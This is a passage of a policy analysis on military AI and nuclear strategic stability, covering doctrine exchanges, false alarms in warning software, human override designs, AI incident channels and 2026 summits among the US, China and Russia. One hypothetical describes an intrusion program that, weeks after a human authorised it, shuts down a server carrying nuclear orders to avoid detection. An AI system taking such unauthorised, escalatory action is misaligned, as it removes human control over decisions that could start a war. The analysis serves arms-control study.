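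The engineers would be most useful in discussions of testing. If a government reports that its warning software raised no false alarm in 3,000 simulated cases, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule (with 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, software that sorts 100 unclear signals a day would raise a false alarm every ten days on average. The calculation also assumes that the simulated cases resemble real ones.

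Governments could describe some safeguards without revealing how well they work. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that warning systems use different types of sensor and separate programs, trained on different data, that can check each other's results. They also recommend keeping warning systems separate from launch systems, so that only people connect the two. A government could confirm that it follows these recommendations without identifying its sensors.

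A rival that asks whether humans can override a warning system should ask what the system does if nobody intervenes. In one system, software flags an attack and nothing happens until an officer confirms it. In another, the software passes the warning up the chain unless an officer stops it within 30 seconds. A human can override the machine in both, but only the first is safe if the officer hesitates. The rival should also ask about training, because American Patriot air-defence units hit friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq even though people were supervising them.

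The last topic, failure, needs the most preparation, because other governments may not believe a fault report made during a crisis. For example, a Russian underwater drone might lose contact and drift towards an American submarine base. Moscow could report the fault, but Washington might suspect a trick to delay its response. The two governments could agree beforehand that whichever of them reports a fault will give the drone's last known position, disclose whether it is armed, and pull back any other drones nearby. Washington could check at least part of that for itself.

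The United States and Russia already have centres, staffed around the clock, that could carry such a message. Shah notes that not every pair of P5 states has something comparable and that no channel links all five. He also warns that AI could make officials doubt whether a message is authentic, so the P5 would need to agree on how to verify messages.

Governments could then test all four answers together by walking through an invented crisis. Shah suggests that each government describe in general terms how its doctrine would apply as the crisis worsened. To add AI to the exercise, the chair might announce that one side's warning software had reported an attack and the other side's hotline had gone silent. Officials would have to say who would review the warning next and what they would want to hear from their rival.

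### Would anyone believe the answers?

Governments can easily make statements about their doctrine, and rivals can't easily check them. The Soviet Union shows how misleading official doctrine can be. Colonels Sládeček and Štěpánek recall a military exercise in Prague in 1961, at which a Soviet general, Antonov, told an officer that an enemy nuclear attack was 20 minutes away and that two sources had confirmed it. The officer decided to strike first. Antonov told him that this made him the aggressor, since their side had declared that it would not use nuclear weapons first. But according to the colonels, Soviet strategy came to rest on such a pre-emptive strike. A Western officer at a doctrine seminar in those years would presumably have heard only about the promise not to strike first with nuclear weapons.

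Müller (2001), in *Multinational Security Cooperation and Military Doctrines in the OSCE Area*, a paper for that year's Vienna seminar, makes a good case that official doctrine is useful because others can compare it with the forces they observe. If a state declares a defensive doctrine but builds forces for attack, others can learn something about its intentions from the contradiction. If it declares an aggressive doctrine without the forces to carry it out, it is bluffing, and others can ask what it is afraid of.

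Checking a government's stated doctrine against what it does works less well for AI, because a rival can't see software the way it can count tanks. It can still find clues in exercises, purchases, training manuals and accidents. If a government said that officers always check the output of its warning software, but gave them only ten seconds to do so in exercises, a rival that found out would have reason to doubt that the checks were thorough.

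A rival's credibility also depends on the topic. Neither side wants a software fault to start a war, so both have a reason to be honest about how they would report such a fault. Their interests conflict on launcher tracking. A side with good software may hide it to protect its advantage, while a side with poor software may exaggerate to deter its rival. An AI session would therefore probably be most informative about accidents and least informative about launcher tracking, the capability that most threatens a second strike.

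Disclosure can also help an attacker. If a government reveals that it trained its warning software mostly on attacks from the north, its rival learns to attack from the south. China has particular reason to be careful, because its deterrent long depended on rivals not knowing what it had. The usual answer is to disclose rules and procedures but keep code, data and sensor locations secret. The Pentagon has published its directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, apparently without harm. But the facts that are safest to disclose are often the least informative. A possible exception is what happens if an officer does nothing. This matters a great deal to a rival worried about accidents, and disclosing it need not reveal how to fool the system.

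Critics are mostly right that exchanges stop when relations worsen. The P5 held no formal conferences in 2017 or 2018, Russia downgraded its participation in the Vienna seminar a year before it invaded Ukraine, and the United States suspended the bilateral dialogue within days of the invasion. Boycotting a meeting can also be useful as a signal, especially when the meeting is senior. Alexander Graef, a researcher in Hamburg, told Liechtenstein that Russia's absence from Vienna was a "carefully prepared political signal".

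The P5's lower-level meetings are the exception, because they survived the worst crisis in relations since the Cold War. Their survival suggests holding AI sessions among experts, on fixed dates and without a joint statement. Countryman proposed something similar for the P5 in 2025, with nine or ten meetings a year, no veto over topics and less effort spent on communiqués. Britain held two meetings in its first months as chair. Experts can exchange doctrine even though they can't commit their governments to much.

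### Have exchanges changed anything?

There is little evidence that doctrine exchanges change beliefs, and even less that they change behaviour. Hoell and Persbo's project interviewed more than 60 officials and experts, and officials from all five nuclear powers spoke of the "immense value" of the doctrine talks. But at their 2020 conference, the five governments declined to give an example of a misunderstanding they had cleared up. Hoell and Persbo think the governments probably wanted to avoid embarrassing anyone. That is plausible, but officials would have praised the talks even if they had achieved nothing, because the talks help them show other countries that they take disarmament seriously.

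The Czechoslovak colonels are better witnesses, because they had no process to defend and said which beliefs needed correcting. However, they were writing in 1992, after the end of both communist rule in their country and the Warsaw Pact, when they could have learned about NATO's doctrine from a library. Müller also gives most of the credit to changes in Soviet doctrine and forces, and writes that real security cooperation began only when the Soviet Union had made these changes "explicitly and credibly". Western governments could see the forces change, which probably convinced them more than any speech in Vienna.

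The P5's best-known statement, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", came out of a meeting of senior officials in December 2021. Within two months of its publication, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Putin was making nuclear threats. The talks may have helped Western officials interpret those threats and so made them less dangerous, but nobody has published evidence of this.

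Governments could collect better evidence themselves. Before and after a session on AI, American officials could write down what they believed about China's use of AI in its warning systems and how confident they were. If their answers never changed over several sessions, they would have good reason to try a different format. They wouldn't need China's permission, and they could keep the results secret.

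## The 2026 summits in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed strategic stability and AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. In November Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen, where the three presidents committed to strategic stability in a declaration that did not mention AI.

### Beijing: a "constructive" kind of stability

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). Xi proposed that the two countries build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which commentators shorten to "constructive strategic stability". According to Asia Society's *China 5*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, Beijing treated the phrase as the summit's main result and as guidance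 for the next three years and beyond. The White House used similar language.

In Beijing's official interpretation, the two countries should expand their shared interests, avoid zero-sum competition, prevent sharp swings in their relations, and avoid conflict, confrontation and war. The last aim falls under Warner's second level, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers. The others belong to his third and broadest level, and none concerns nuclear forces.

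The trade war of 2025 shows how far this is from the nuclear meaning. It was a sharp swing in relations, the kind of instability that Xi's phrase is meant to rule out. By the 1990 test, it didn't affect stability, because tariffs don't make missile submarines easier to find. Conversely, trade and diplomacy could go well while one country perfected software for finding the other's missile trucks.

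Lizzi Lee, one of the newsletter's contributors, thinks China wants fewer shocks from abroad while its economy is weak, and wants recognition as America's equal. If so, a loosely defined term suits China well. Five days after meeting Trump, Xi hosted Putin and signed a statement calling American missile defence a threat to stability. He thus used the same term for friendlier relations with Washington and for a complaint against it.

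China and the United States also agreed at the Beijing summit to hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the dialogue on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His reported remarks covered AI's development, its governance and the common welfare, but not nuclear weapons.

### Washington: two names for one dialogue

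The following September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare Xi's state visit. Lonergan writes that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also reported AI talks that week. Those talks probably explain why both governments later spoke of the "next" exchange.

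Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, the White House published the US government's list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese government's list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

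| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list, released the next day, uses "AI" throughout. Either Beijing thought the new name applied only to American documents, or the two governments understood the agreement differently.

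Trump dislikes the name "artificial intelligence" and calls the same technology "super intelligence". AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. A program that picks out missile trucks in satellite pictures or a neural network that sorts radar signals is super intelligence only in Trump's sense. The American and Chinese texts cover the same technology only if his sense applies. If a later administration adopted the researchers' sense, the dialogue would no longer cover most military software. Even in Trump's sense, the two governments still have to decide which software counts as AI.

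The sentence that "AI must be kept under human control" comes from a separate Chinese account of the leaders' conversation, which Lonergan quotes. It covers all AI, so it is much broader than the promise Xi made with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it isn't among the eight results that China listed as agreed, so it was probably Xi's own position. It is also too broad to apply literally, since even spam filters delete messages without human approval. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which gives them a topic to discuss but doesn't commit either government to anything.

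### Respect, fairness and reciprocity

China put strategic stability first on its list and AI seventh. The two countries would build their relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xi said this added new substance to the idea, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). The White House used forms of two of those three words, "fair" and "reciprocal", in the title of its fact sheet.

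Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, explained all three to reporters, as Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) records:

- Respect means accepting each other's sovereignty, territorial integrity, social system and core interests.
- Fairness means cooperating for mutual benefit, settling differences through consultation, and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage".
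- Reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other or bullies it, and that each side's concerns get equal treatment.

This is the most detailed explanation of the phrase that either government has given, and it leaves out nuclear weapons. The rule about absolute advantage still matters for AI because its wording is close to that of China's 2021 position paper on military AI. American policy would have trouble complying with the rule. Trump has said of competition with China that "whoever wins AI wins", and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. China's latest five-year plan might not comply either because, as Lonergan points out, it aims for the leading position in science and technology.

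Trump probably did not think he was accepting a limit on American AI when he agreed to the phrase. But a Chinese official who objected to export controls on AI chips could now cite Wang's definition as well as the 2016 statement. An American official who understood the phrase in its nuclear sense would be baffled by the objection.

### What would count as an incident?

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet does not explain what an SI incident is. The Chinese list does not explain it either. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

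There are at least three possible rules. The original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted a way to discuss fast-moving incidents that cross or might cross borders, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Specialists on military AI worry most about malfunctions that could look like an attack. Some plausible events would fall under one of these rules but not another.

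| Invented incident | Threatens national security? | Crosses a border? | Could look like an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use an AI model to shut down hospitals in both countries | Probably | Yes | Possibly |
| A military AI program spreads from its target into the other country's power grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear warning software reports an attack that isn't happening, and officers catch the error | Yes | No | Only if forces had already moved |

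The false warning is the most dangerous of the three for crisis stability, and the border rule would not cover it. The government would also have good reason to keep quiet, because reporting the fault would reveal a weakness in its warning system to its rival. But if officers had sent bombers into the air before they found the mistake, the rival might have seen them without knowing why they took off. One workable rule would be to report any AI fault that changes the readiness of forces the other side can observe. The government could then explain the movement without describing the software.

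The governments would also have to decide whether to use the AI channel or a military one in a crisis. China's list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as light on details. If an uncrewed submarine malfunctioned near a naval base, Washington might wait for a message from the Chinese navy while Beijing tried to send one through the AI channel.

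A call on a new channel might also go unanswered. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls on the existing military line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. A new channel would have the same problem if it required the same chain of approval. It might help if both leaders authorised duty officers in advance to send a few fixed messages, such as "this operation was not planned and we are investigating".

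### What the experts proposed

About two weeks before the Washington summit, an American and a Chinese member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published their own proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. She reasoned that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by someone else, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

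Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI that autonomously decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same term to justify different amounts of autonomy.

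Sisson's rule and Jiang's red line about command systems specify who may start an attack but do not forbid one. If a general ordered an AI program to disable the other side's command network, both countries could say they had kept the rules. Pakistan went further in its reply to the UN, suggesting a ban on any use of AI to target nuclear command systems. As AsiaOne describes them, neither expert's proposal covers software that tracks missile launchers.

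The proposals would also be hard to apply to an operation with several stages. Suppose an officer authorises a program to enter a foreign network and map it. Three weeks later the program shuts down a server to avoid detection, and the server turns out to carry nuclear orders. A human started the intrusion, but no human decided to attack the command system. Whether this breaks Sisson's rule depends on what "initiate" means, and Jiang is right that the two sides need to agree on what such terms mean first. The glossaries from the same dialogue show that American and Chinese experts still define meaningful human control differently.

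Jiang argues for a hotline because machines act so quickly. One country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had found out what happened. A hotline would let the first government explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. It would be too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could keep people from continuing it. In May, Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua centre that co-organises the dialogue, had similarly warned that others could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. China's official papers warn of miscalculation, and both Jiang and Xiao describe how it could happen.

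Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The two governments set up an incident channel two weeks later, but that is too soon for the experts to deserve much credit.

Who attends the talks may matter as much as what the experts suggest. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could affect strategic stability. Washington has no equivalent office. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. In September 2026, the two countries' economic teams held the AI talks. These teams can set up a channel quickly,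 but they lack expertise in how nuclear warning systems fail.

### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no means of verification or enforcement, so criticising them for failing as arms control makes little sense. They are meant to reduce secrecy and give two rivals a way to talk before an accident escalates. Bessent described the purpose similarly, as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

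This fits what American officials have been willing to accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. At the October event James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no", citing differing views of the risks and a lack of the data such negotiations need.

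Lonergan is right to classify the channel as a confidence-building measure. Such a measure needs less precise definitions than a limit on weapons, because nobody has to prove a violation, but both sides still need to know which events it covers. If Washington believes that Beijing has promised to report a certain kind of incident, and one happens without a message, American officials may conclude that it was deliberate. Before the channel existed, they could not have inferred anything from silence, so a vague promise to communicate could make a crisis slightly worse.

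Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about incidents that worry it, some of it already public, and expands from there. Officials would learn through practice what the other side considers an incident. But this could take years, and the first serious case may come sooner.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent still described it as yet to happen. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, he said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before their release. Model testing is a subject for civilian regulators and companies. It has some bearing on military AI, since armed forces also need to know when a model is unreliable, but talks about testing would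 not cover the nuclear questions unless somebody raised them.

### Shenzhen: a declaration without AI

For a few days in November, an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons looked likely. On 11 November the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing AI in the nuclear sphere and might put it on the agenda of a meeting between their presidents. According to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary, they aimed to agree on controls for such uses of AI. The negotiators had spent several weeks on the agenda and had dropped the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons from it. Kim's *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중* (2026), a South Korean account of the same report, adds that they were turning to global governance questions on which the three countries could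 agree more easily.

Xi, Putin and Trump met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration, printed in full in People's Daily's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the opening paragraph they committed to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". They then promised to reform the UN, supply more refined petroleum, and oppose abuses of jurisdiction by the International Criminal Court. In the fourth point they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

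The presidents did not define strategic stability. The term appears in the introduction, beside "international security", rather than in the point about nuclear weapons, which suggests a broad meaning but does not prove it. Each president could sign with a different meaning in mind. Putin and Xi have their 2016 definition and their later lists of American weapons. Xi also has a "constructive" version for relations with Washington. American officials have used the term for both nuclear forces and the avoidance of war.

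Their remarks that day also differed, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports. Trump talked about reducing both the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. Xi talked about preventing nuclear war, keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and maintaining "global strategic stability", but did not mention reductions in the quoted remarks. Putin said the three countries, as victors of the Second World War, shared responsibility for keeping the peace.

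### Why AI was missing

The simplest explanation is that the presidents never intended to reach an agreement on AI. The *South China Morning Post* relied on unnamed sources, and the Russian and South Korean articles repeat its report without confirming it. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, had both confirmed that their governments wanted to discuss nuclear weapons, but Kommersant quotes neither of them on AI. Still, the *Post* correctly reported that the declaration would leave out Ukraine and North Korea, so its sources probably knew something about the drafting.

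Perhaps the three governments tried to agree on wording and failed. If so, Russia is the most likely to have objected. China and the United States already had their 2024 sentence on human control to work from, while Russia had reportedly opposed the AI passage at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in the spring. Or the United States may have objected, given Kratsios's warning about global governance, though that May the Trump administration had repeated the American promise to keep a human in the loop. Nobody has published a draft or an account of the talks, so this explanation is based on the governments' earlier behaviour.

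China's reluctance to discuss its arsenal is a weaker explanation. Peskov said that Beijing opposed putting nuclear disarmament on the agenda, which could explain why the declaration gives no numbers and uses the cautious phrase "reducing nuclear risks". It doesn't explain why the declaration omits AI, since a promise of human control would not require China to give up any warheads, and China had already made such a promise.

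The governments may instead have left AI for other talks. The United States and China had their own dialogue on AI, which Bessent expected to advance in Shenzhen, and Russia had no part in it. AI in warning and command systems could also come up in the new dialogue on nuclear risks, because the declaration does not specify which risks the dialogue will cover. Dividing the topics this way would be sensible if it was deliberate, but the text is equally consistent with the presidents having forgotten the subject or given up on it.

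The evidence slightly favors the explanation that the governments could not agree on wording and then decided to leave the matter for later. Drafters who needed a short text in a few weeks had good reason to drop a contested sentence. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) found few tangible results of any kind from Trump's trip.

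The declaration sets no date or agenda for the nuclear dialogue and does not say how senior the participants will be. At the start of December there were still no negotiations to replace New START. Trump and Xi expected to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami, but any three-way promise about AI in nuclear command would also need Putin's signature.
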